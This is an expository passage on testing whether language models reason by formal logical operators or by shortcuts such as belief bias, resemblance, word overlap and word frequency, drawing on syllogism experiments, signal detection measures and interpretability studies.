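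In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen interprets AI's success in mathematics as support for connectionism. He wrote about earlier results, such as a language model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the argument applies equally to proofs in Lean. In his view, people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort, and it is not an innate part of human thought. They use external symbols, such as written equations, as tools, and with practice they internalise approximations of them. Networks can do the same, while intuition and pattern recognition guide the search for a proof.

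Lampinen cites one of his own experiments, in which people worked through examples from group theory and then scored near chance on questions about the general rules. He also points to errors in published mathematics, which would be surprising if human reasoning used a system that guaranteed valid steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a classical system also makes errors when memory or attention fails.

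For AI, he compares DeepMind's 2024 system, which reasoned in Lean and reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with a 2025 system that reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. The better result therefore did not require a built-in formal language. But removing Lean may not have caused the improvement, because the underlying models had also changed.

If Lampinen is right, a network's internal operators should be approximations that work best on the kind of material it was trained on, and external symbols should help most where the approximations are poor. One could test this by giving a network the same inferences in standard notation, in prose and in a newly invented notation, and having it answer first immediately and then after writing out the steps. A network with fully general operators should lose little accuracy in the new notation, provided it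 has already read single statements in that notation correctly.

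## Testing whether conclusions depend on subject matter

A network may infer q from "p or q" and "not p" in standard notation, prose and an invented code, but reject the same inference when its training text contradicts q. To test for this, a researcher keeps the logical form fixed and changes what the sentences are about. A changed answer isn't always a mistake, though, because some good inferences depend on subject matter.

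### Inferences that rest on the meaning of words

"Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" is a good inference, but it isn't a formal one, because it fails if "larger than" replaces "west of". The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called such inferences *material* in *Inference and Meaning* (1953). Robert Brandom, who uses the Pittsburgh example in *Making It Explicit* (1994), built a theory of meaning on them.

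A logician might reply that the inference has an unstated premise, "if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first", and that adding this premise makes it formal. Sellars and Brandom think it needs no such premise, because accepting the inference is part of understanding "west" and "east". Brandom then explains formal inferences in terms of material ones, as the good inferences that remain good however their non-logical words are replaced.

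On this view, a learner could make many good inferences before it has any formal operator. Such a network would be sensitive to content without being biased by belief, because a material inference depends on how the conclusion relates to the premise, while an answer that follows belief depends on whether the conclusion is true. The table shows how three imaginary reasoners would respond: one that uses only logical form, one that also uses the meanings of words, and one that accepts any conclusion it believes.

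| Inference | Form only | Form and meaning | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh | reject | accept | accept |
| Philadelphia is west of Pittsburgh, so Pittsburgh is east of Philadelphia | reject | accept | reject |
| Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Chicago | reject | reject | accept |
| Philadelphia is north or west of Pittsburgh, and it is not north, so it is west | accept | accept | reject |

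*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) contains pairs of items that test more finely whether a reasoner uses meaning. In one pair, a painting is either north of Ali or in front of Ali, and then Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali in the first story, but it is now behind Ali in the second. The stories differ only in the direction phrase, so a reasoner has to use its meaning to get both right.

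### Crossing validity with belief

The standard test uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories by "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". It combines valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. These examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

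| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

A control version replaces the categories with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", so belief should have no influence, as with the invented nouns used to test "or". A formal operator should work as well on these as on familiar words, while a reasoner that relies on material inferences should do worse because the words have no meanings. A model could still use the shortcut of checking which words the premises and conclusion share.

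A complication for the four-way design is that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. If a network rejects the argument about whales, it may be responding to the premise "all mammals walk" rather than to the conclusion. An argument such as "all dogs are cats; all cats are canines; so all dogs are canines" can help distinguish these two explanations. It is valid and has false premises but a true conclusion, so a network should reject it if it responds to false premises and accept it if it responds to the conclusion.

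### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose a reasoner accepts arguments at these invented rates:

| Conclusion | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Unbelievable | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Both the difference and the accuracy suggest that the reasoner is better at telling valid from invalid arguments when it doesn't believe the conclusion. Signal detection theory offers another explanation. It assumes that the amount of evidence for "valid" varies from one argument to the next and is higher on average for valid arguments. The reasoner answers "valid" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it accept more of both valid and invalid arguments without making it better at telling them apart.

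If the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments, two formulas separate discrimination from the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models' refusals of unsafe and safe requests. Here H is the acceptance rate for valid arguments and F the rate for invalid ones:

```
sensitivity   d'  =  z(H) − z(F)
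criterion     c   =  −½ [z(H) + z(F)]
```

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 0.5, about 0.50 for 0.69 and about 1.48 for 0.93. For believable conclusions, d' is 1.48 − 0.50 = 0.98. For unbelievable ones, it is 0.50 − (−0.50), about 1.0, so the reasoner tells valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases. The criterion, which is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is −0.99 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones, so belief lowered the threshold by about one standard deviation.

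The acceptance rates were misleading because the normal curve flattens towards its ends. The same distance along the evidence scale changes the acceptance rate by 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve but by only 24 near the top.

When an observed rate is 0 or 1, z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of arguments. A researcher can also avoid the threshold by showing a valid and an invalid argument together and asking which is valid, with equally believable conclusions so that belief favours neither answer. The reasoner in the example would choose correctly about 76% of the time with either kind of conclusion.

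### Belief and subject matter in human reasoning

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people accepted 89% of valid arguments and 71% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, but only 56% and 10% when they were unbelievable. The formulas give a criterion of −0.9 for believable conclusions and 0.6 for unbelievable ones, which is a large shift. They also give a higher sensitivity for unbelievable conclusions (1.4 compared with 0.7), as if people reason more carefully when they doubt the result.

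Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disputed that second effect. They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, which shows how the same person would answer at several thresholds, and fitted a signal detection model to the ratings. They concluded that belief bias is only a shift in people's tendency to answer "valid".

Other experiments show effects of subject matter that have little to do with belief. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant chooses which to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic reasoning schemas*, used a rule about permission, "if one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P". This rule names no familiar action, yet 61% of people solved it,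 compared with 19% for an arbitrary rule about cards.

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) reversed a social rule to get "if you pay the cost, then you take the benefit". Someone who pays and gets nothing breaks this rule, but most participants looked for people who took the benefit without paying. She argued that the mind has a specialised procedure for detecting cheats. Her participants may still have understood "if" in the ordinary way, since looking for people who break a rule is a different task from finding out whether a rule is true.

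### Language models up to 2025

Lampinen and colleagues compared language models with people on syllogisms, the Wason task and simple one-step inferences in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), which first appeared in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. The models reasoned better about believable or realistic situations, and tended to label arguments valid when their conclusions were believable. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave models several possible conclusions to choose from, and the models tended to choose plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises.

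Some human-like errors in these comparisons do not depend on content. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe et al., 2026) reviews earlier work that also found conversion errors, such as taking "all A are B" to mean "all B are A", and atmosphere effects, in which the conclusion repeats quantifiers from the premises. Both can occur with nonsense words, so they are better evidence of how a model handles "all" and "some" than of how subject matter influences it.

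Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) judged validity correctly at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the ordinary and the nonsense version of an argument 99.2% of the time. This is strong evidence that its answers on simple syllogisms depend on form, although it does not show what produces them.

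The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. The bias score, which is accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict, averaged 10.8 percentage points over the 14 models. But the published totals imply that the score counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments are invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore get a bias score of 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers.

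Qwen3-Next 80B A3B Thinking accepted only 42.8% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. If it did so regardless of content, its score would be about 30 points, close to the reported 28.0, so belief is not needed to explain the score. The invented reasoner above gives only yes/no answers and its accuracy is still misleading, contrary to Poddar and colleagues' argument that such answers avoid the problems that led psychologists to use signal detection theory. Agreement between ordinary and nonsense versions can also mislead. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to both versions 92.1% of the time while accepting only 16.2% of valid arguments.

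### How models represent validity and plausibility

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (October 2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi looked for the source of the bias inside ten open models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The syllogisms cover all 64 pairs of premise types, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. "Plausible" here means that the conclusion is true in the real world.

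Their measure, the content effect, is the average of two differences in accuracy, one for valid and one for invalid arguments. It is 1 if plausibility alone determines the answers and 0 if plausibility has no influence. When the models had to answer immediately, their content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418. The invented reasoner above would have a content effect of 0.31, so a large content effect can occur with equal discrimination.

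Their accuracies can be converted into acceptance rates to see how belief affected the answers. The table does this for the two main models when they answer immediately, with the correction for extreme rates.

| Model | Conclusion | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | plausible | 100% | 32.5% | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | implausible | 60.9% | 2.0% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
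| Qwen3-14B | plausible | 97.3% | 9.2% | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | implausible | 60.9% | 2.9% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The criterion shifted substantially in both models. The drop in sensitivity for Qwen2.5-32B is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. For Qwen3-14B, the drop is about two and a half standard errors, which suggests that this model, unlike the people in the 1983 study, was also worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was implausible. False premises could explain this, because every valid argument with an implausible conclusion has at least one.

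To see how the models represented validity, the researchers averaged a model's internal state just before the answer over all the arguments it called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gave a vector pointing from "invalid" to "valid". They made a plausibility vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The validity and plausibility vectors had a similarity between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two main models. The similarity between validity and two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category includes another, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

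They then used steering to test whether the vectors affect the answers. Steering adds a vector to the current state or subtracts one from it, whereas activation patching copies in the state from another input. In some late layers, the plausibility vector reversed most judgments of validity, and the validity vector reversed most judgments of plausibility. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in similarity between the two vectors was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

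This correlation may partly come from the method, because the validity vector is based on the model's own answers, right or wrong. About 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. A biased model's "validity" vector will therefore partly reflect plausibility, even if the model represents valid form separately. "Valid" and "true" are also both positive answers, and the control concepts do not fully rule out a shared direction for "yes". Steering along such a direction would move the threshold for every argument, much as belief does in the invented example.

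When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. It hardly changed in Qwen3-32B, where it was already 0.063. The two vectors stayed about as similar as before, so reasoning did not reduce the effect by separating them. This is also evidence that bias in the answers is not the only source of the similarity. The researchers then tried to separate the vectors directly by adding the average difference between the states in the two tasks. This reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.072 and left its accuracy about the same.

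Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the models confuse the two properties because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises. If so, training on valid arguments with false premises should weaken the effect.

### Results from 2026

The largest comparison of people and reasoning models tested material inferences, which depend on the meanings of the words involved, instead of syllogisms. For example, if Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Max is taller than Zoe, but the same inference fails for "is a friend of". Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish two ways of making these inferences. A reasoner can compare ranks it has already learned, as when someone judges that windmills are larger than toasters, or it can work through the stated relations one at a time.

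Learned ranks are easier to compare when they are far apart, so accuracy should rise with the distance between the items in the order. Working through the premises instead takes more steps at greater distances, so accuracy should fall. In one experiment, people read eight statements ordering nine animals by weight and judged which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. When the statements gave the animals' real order, accuracy rose with distance. When the order was shuffled, accuracy was lower overall and fell with distance, and people took longer to answer about animals further apart.

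Language models showed a similar conflict. The researchers gave them real items, such as US states ordered by population, and stated either the real order or its reverse. Without written reasoning, accuracy was higher for the real order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and type of item. With more room to reason, accuracy on the reversed order rose in 98 of the 110. Qwen3-32B needed more reasoning for items that were further apart.

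Conflict with earlier information also affects how models reason about what is normally the case. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it, and found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1's bias on the benchmark's scale was 0.94 for reasoning from defaults and 0.25 for reasoning about inherited properties. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

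A model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" remains a problem for all such tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current reasoning models can still have an extreme lean, in a direction that depends on the model. Under its scoring method, a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a public competition, asked entrants to judge syllogisms regardless of their content. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a system's score was its accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the content effect. If both are in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 points scores only 34. Chance alone can produce an effect of that size, since with 50 arguments in each of the four groups and 80% accuracy in all of them, the standard error of the content effect is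 5.7 points. A high score also need not reflect a learned operator. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that uses a language model to translate each argument into first-order logic and a conventional theorem prover to decide whether it is valid.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that reasoning weakens the influence of belief in many models, but they do not measure the size of the effect in the strongest systems of late 2026.

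### Whether conflict can reveal competence

Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects to all experiments that set belief against logic. He compares them to studying how people walk by chaining weights to their ankles. If the participants fall, we learn about the effect of the weights but very little about walking. Likewise, a conflict task shows how something interferes with reasoning but underestimates the reasoner's *competence*, meaning what the reasoner can do without interference.

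One historical example is Jean Piaget's test of number. Piaget showed children two equal rows of coins, then spread one row out. Children as old as six said that the rows no longer had the same number of coins, and he concluded that they could not reason about number itself. Later researchers designed tasks without the misleading cue and found that much younger children understood number, even though the researchers never fully explained why Piaget's task is hard.

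Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, disagrees with Feiman about what people's difficulties with logic show, though neither was replying to the other. Lupyan was answering Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, and Feiman was answering a theory of fast and slow thinking. Lupyan argues that if operators like "and" and "or" underlay ordinary thought, simple logical rules would be easy. In fact, children under about five have great trouble learning categories defined by such rules, and adults find exclusive "or" hard. Adults do well with coloured circles and triangles, but even on very simple rules their performance depends on how easily they can name the features.

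Feiman's objection does not explain these examples, because no belief conflicts with the right answer when someone learns an exclusive "or" rule. Some other limit on performance, such as memory or the length of the rule, would have to explain the difficulty. But Lupyan's examples do not show that belief bias in syllogisms comes from the operators.

Researchers can look inside a network for competence that its answers do not show. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether statements with and without "not" were true, before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model's internal state, but several models did not use this information in their answers until after that training. A probe's success does not prove that the model could have used the information. In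 *DERELAB*, the gap appeared in the answers themselves. When new evidence weakened a conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognised this 95.4% of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3% of the time.

Russin and colleagues separated knowledge from reasoning by intervening in Qwen3-32B. When they erased the direction that encodes learned ranks, direct answers about familiar items got worse, but answers after reasoning did not. When they disabled 32 attention heads that read the stated relations, answers after reasoning got worse, with little effect on direct answers. This favours Feiman's view that the reasoning ability works but something else can obstruct it. Russin and colleagues also point out that people show belief bias even when they take their time and reason aloud. This is a difficulty for Feiman's view, because content may interfere with the reasoning steps as well as the final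 answer.

A better test of the disagreement would leave belief out. A researcher could teach a model that "wudsy" means "circle or blue", then teach it a second word with the same truth table for two features that have no short names, such as an irregular outline and a particular mixture of textures. The model would first have to recognise each feature equally well on its own. If it then applied both words equally well and made mistakes only when a belief opposed the answer, the result would support Feiman's view. Lupyan's view predicts that the model would do worse with the hard-to-name features even if it recognised them equally well.

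## Testing for resemblance and co-occurrence instead of logic

A network could pass many tests of "or" without containing anything that works like a logical operator. It might compare each new case with cases it has stored, or give whatever answer usually appears alongside the words in the question. Both methods often produce the right answer, so a tester has to find inputs on which they produce the wrong one.

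### Labelling by resemblance

A resemblance mechanism stores labelled examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar example. Psychologists have also modelled human rule learning this way. The simplest version is the *nearest-neighbour* rule, which counts the features on which the new case differs from each stored example and copies the label of the example with the fewest differences. It breaks ties at random.

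This rule reproduces any truth function when it stores all four rows of the truth table, because every new case then has an exact match. Leaving out each row in turn and labeling it from the other three shows what the rule does without an exact match. The features here are "circle" and "blue".

| Case left out | Exclusive "or": correct label | Labels of the two nearest | Chance of being right | Inclusive "or": correct label | Labels of the two nearest | Chance of being right |
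|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | false | true, true | 0 | true | true, true | 1 |
| Circle, not blue | true | false, false | 0 | true | true, false | 1/2 |
| Blue, not a circle | true | false, false | 0 | true | true, false | 1/2 |
| Neither | false | true, true | 0 | false | true, true | 0 |
| **Expected score** | | | **0 of 4** | | | **2 of 4** |

The two cases nearest to the missing one each differ from it in a single feature. Changing one feature always reverses the result of exclusive "or", so both neighbours have the wrong label. With inclusive "or", some neighbours have the right label, and the rule gets two of the four cases right on average.

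A low score here doesn't by itself show that a learner relies on resemblance, because a learner that has the operator also has to guess when three rows leave two truth functions open. Leaving out single objects from the collection of 27 is fairer, since other objects on the same row remain. Each object then has six nearest neighbours, two for each feature that could change. A majority vote among these neighbours labels all 27 objects correctly for inclusive "or", because at least four of the six always share the object's label. For exclusive "or", it labels 18 correctly on average and gets all three blue circles wrong. A learner can therefore score perfectly on new objects without having an "or" operator.

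A tester can prevent this by choosing the examples. Suppose these six objects are the only ones with labels:

- Wudsy: a small blue square, a small red circle, a large blue circle
- Not wudsy: a small green triangle, a large red triangle, a large green square

The test object is a small red square. It differs from the blue square and the red circle in one feature and from every other example in at least two, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it "wudsy". A learner that uses the rule "circle or blue" labels it "not wudsy". Some more complicated rules also fit the six labels, so the tester needs several such sets.

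### Answering by co-occurrence

A co-occurrence mechanism produces answers based on how often words appear together in the training text, regardless of the logical relation between them. Given the premises that the keys are in the car or the kitchen and that they are not in the car, it may output "kitchen" because "keys" and "kitchen" often occur together. That answer is correct, but the mechanism would still output "kitchen" if the second premise ruled out the kitchen instead.

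Co-occurrence can imitate an operator more closely than this. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, set out a derivation, due to Allen and Hospedales, in which adding two word vectors acts like "and". It uses *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more likely a word w becomes when a word c is nearby:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w | c) / p(w) ]

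The derivation assumes that each word has a vector v and each context word a vector u, and that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives the PMI exactly:

v_w · u_c = PMI(w, c)

It also assumes that a word w meaning "a and b" has probabilities that multiply, both overall and near every context word:

p(w) = p(a) × p(b)

p(w | c) = p(a | c) × p(b | c)

Dividing the last equation by the one before it and taking logarithms gives

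PMI(w, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c)

so v_w · u_c = (v_a + v_b) · u_c for every context word. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, this is possible only when v_w = v_a + v_b. For example, if "royal" is 8 times as likely as usual near "throne" and "woman" is 1.5 times as likely, then "queen" should be 12 times as likely. Logarithms turn the multiplication into the addition of vectors.

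Naito and colleagues derive counterparts for the other operators. The vector for "a or b" is roughly the average of the two word vectors, weighted by word frequency, if all the PMI values are small. "Not a" makes sense only within a category: the opposite of "mother" is "father" in the category of parents, but "daughter" in the parent-child relation. In the category containing only a and b, "not a" is roughly v_b minus the vector for "a or b". Adding the vector for "a or b" gives v_b, which matches the elimination inference (from "a or b" and "not a", infer b), but only because the category already limits the options to a and b.

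Vector addition differs from "and" in other ways. "A circle and a circle" means the same as "a circle", but adding the vector for "circle" to itself doubles it. The assumption fails here as well, since p(a) × p(a) is not p(a) for any ordinary word. "A red circle and a blue square" also has the same sum as "a blue circle and a red square", because addition ignores which words belong together.

The match with real word vectors is loose. Common methods for producing these vectors introduce terms that break the PMI equation, although subtracting the frequency-weighted average of all the vectors removes much of the error. Naito and colleagues then tested sums such as "Thailand" plus "capital", which should give "Bangkok". They scored each sum as one divided by the rank of the correct word, so first place counts as 1 and second as 1/2. The best average was only 0.078. "Or" did much better on artificial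 words, which they made by replacing two random words with a single new one throughout a text. The weighted average of the two original words' vectors nearly always identified the new word from among about two million. These results concern single word vectors, and a Transformer does much more with a sentence than add its word vectors.

### Items on which the rival and the operator disagree

A test item cannot distinguish the operator from a rival mechanism if both predict the same answer. Suppose they predict opposite answers, and a network using either one departs from its prediction on 5% of items. The operator's answer is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from a network that uses the operator as from one that uses the rival. Two such answers on independent items are 361 times as likely. Most test items should therefore be ones where the operator and the rival disagree, with a few others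 to check that the network can do the task.

One simple alternative to logic is a rule that accepts a conclusion when all its words occur in the premises and rejects it otherwise. This rule agrees with inclusive "or" on five of the eight items in the battery. The table shows the other three items and the negated whole.

| Item | Word-overlap rule | Inclusive "or" | "Or" as "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
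| Addition: p, so p or q | reject | valid | invalid |
| Part from whole: p or q, so p | accept | invalid | valid |
| Repetition: p, so p or p | reject | valid | valid |
| Negated whole: not (p or q), so not p | accept | valid | invalid |

A network that accepts the part-from-whole item might treat "or" as "and", or it might be matching words. The repetition and negated-whole items distinguish between these two explanations.

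### Word overlap in inference tasks

The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four networks on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. The strongest was BERT, a Transformer and one of the best language models of its time.

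Training on MNLI does little to discourage the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the conclusion does not. A network can handle those with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

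The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs for which relying on word overlap always gives the answer "follows", and that answer is wrong for half of them. Its nouns and verbs go together plausibly in any order, so a sentence's plausibility doesn't help predict the answer. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS it was right at least 95% of the time when the conclusion followed, but only 4% to 16% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would have given 50%, so scores this low are evidence that BERT consistently applied a wrong rule, as the nearest-neighbour learner did on exclusive "or".

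Two of the sentence patterns test "and" and "or" directly. BERT always accepted the valid step from "The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors" to "The lawyer danced". It also accepted the invalid step from "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" to "The athletes saw the author" 99% of the time. These results could suggest that BERT treats "or" as "and", but it also always inferred "The doctors resigned" from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned". A fault in "or" can't explain that error, so a general tendency to accept parts of the premise is the better explanation.

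People also found HANS hard, but unlike the models, they were about equally accurate whether or not the conclusion followed. Crowd workers were right 75% of the time when it did and 77% when it didn't.

Word overlap still matters in more recent work, though the evidence is weaker. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models mostly did better on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared more wording. This is only a correlation, and paraphrasing a sentence can make it harder in other ways.

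### Statistical clues in logic problems

Word overlap is a flaw in how people collected the data, but even carefully generated logic problems contain clues to their answers. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with problems that use only "if" and "and". Each problem listed facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and cautious, then sad", and the network had to judge whether a further statement was provable. Proofs took up to six steps, and the adjectives' meanings did not affect the answers.

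The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of a proof. That network solved every problem, so BERT has the capacity for the task. They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems generated in two ways. "Rule-priority" sampling picks facts and rules at random, then works out which statements are provable. "Label-priority" sampling first decides which statements will be true, then picks facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any problem in the collection. The table shows accuracy by proof length.

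| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A procedure that follows the rules would do equally well on both kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had instead learned statistical features, and they identify one, the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 92.7% of rule-priority problems with 80 rules.

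To check whether BERT used this clue, they built a set of problems in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the unbalanced problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% accuracy on six-step proofs. This drop is direct evidence that the network used the shortcut, but most of its answers were still correct, so the shortcut explains only part of its accuracy.

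The overall conclusion is too strong for the network trained on rule-priority problems. It was at least 99% accurate on both kinds of problem for proofs of up to two steps, so it may have learned a procedure that worked for short proofs and used statistical clues for longer ones. The other network fits the researchers' account better. Its accuracy on unfamiliar problems rose from 53.0% at two steps to 69.2% at six, whereas a procedure that worked only for short proofs would become less accurate as proofs got longer.

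Removing such clues is expensive. If a share s of the problems with some feature have the same answer, the rarer answer has to fill half of the balanced set. The researcher must then generate k times as many problems, where

k = 0.5 / (1 − s)

Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true", which makes k about 5.5. Also fixing the average rule length raised the share to 97.5% and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raised the share to 99.1% and k to 55.6. Balancing every feature at once is therefore impractical, and there may be features no one has thought of.

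### Frequency and memorisation

BERT had received extra training on the task, so it remained unclear whether language models take similar shortcuts without it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four worked examples in the prompt and no such training. All three models are now several generations old.

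To detect memorisation, the researchers kept each conclusion and replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not imply the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. The right answer was almost always "no" after this change, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises still implied the conclusion. The models wrongly answered "yes" about twice as often when they had separately judged the conclusion to be true. That might reflect belief in the conclusion rather than memory of a particular text.

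Replacing the names gives further evidence of memorisation. "India exports tons of rice, so India exports rice" stays valid for any exporter and any food. When common but random names replaced the originals, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, which suggests that part of the change was a greater tendency to answer "no". If half of the items were valid, these figures give a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the original names and 0.8 with the new ones. The criterion moved from −0.8 to 0.3, towards answering "no". So the familiar names mainly made the model more likely to say "yes", but they also helped it tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

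The other effect concerns word frequency. "Sprint" implies "run", and the more general word is usually the more frequent one. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an inference by assuming that the rarer word implies the more common one. McKenna and colleagues tested this with random premises and with placeholders such as "location X" for names, so that the models could not rely on memory. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to output an incorrect "yes" when the premise was rarer than the conclusion.

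McKenna and colleagues also compared real inferences that fit the frequency pattern with ones that go against it, again using placeholders. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, PaLM fell from 59.9 to 47.3 and LLaMA from 55.3 to 34.9. Relying on frequency alone would have put both models below 0 on the second group. They accept that the remaining performance could come from other biases or from a general ability to infer.

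The effect persists in somewhat newer models. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested four open models, the largest of them Llama-3-70B. They measured how well each model's confidence separated valid from invalid inferences, on a scale up to 100:

| Model | Fits the frequency pattern | Goes against it | After extra training: fits | After extra training: goes against |
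|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The extra training, on a large set of inferences between verbs, raised the scores of the three smaller models by 7 to 18 points on items where frequency favored the correct answer. On items where frequency favored the wrong answer, no model's score changed by more than 3 points, so the training taught the models almost nothing on the items that distinguish frequency from meaning. However, the two groups contain different inferences, and the items where frequency favored the wrong answer could be harder for other reasons.

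These experiments test inferences from one verb to another, so they bear on "or" only indirectly. A compound such as "a circle or blue" is rarer in text than "a circle", so a frequency rule applied to whole phrases would accept the inference from "a circle or blue" to "a circle" and reject the reverse, as if "or" meant "and". Nonsense words help to exclude this explanation because they hardly appear in the training text. The best models in the test by Poddar and colleagues judged syllogisms with such words almost perfectly, which word frequency can't explain, although other patterns in the wording might. None of these experiments measures how far the strongest systems of late 2026 rely on frequency.

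### Retraining on balanced data

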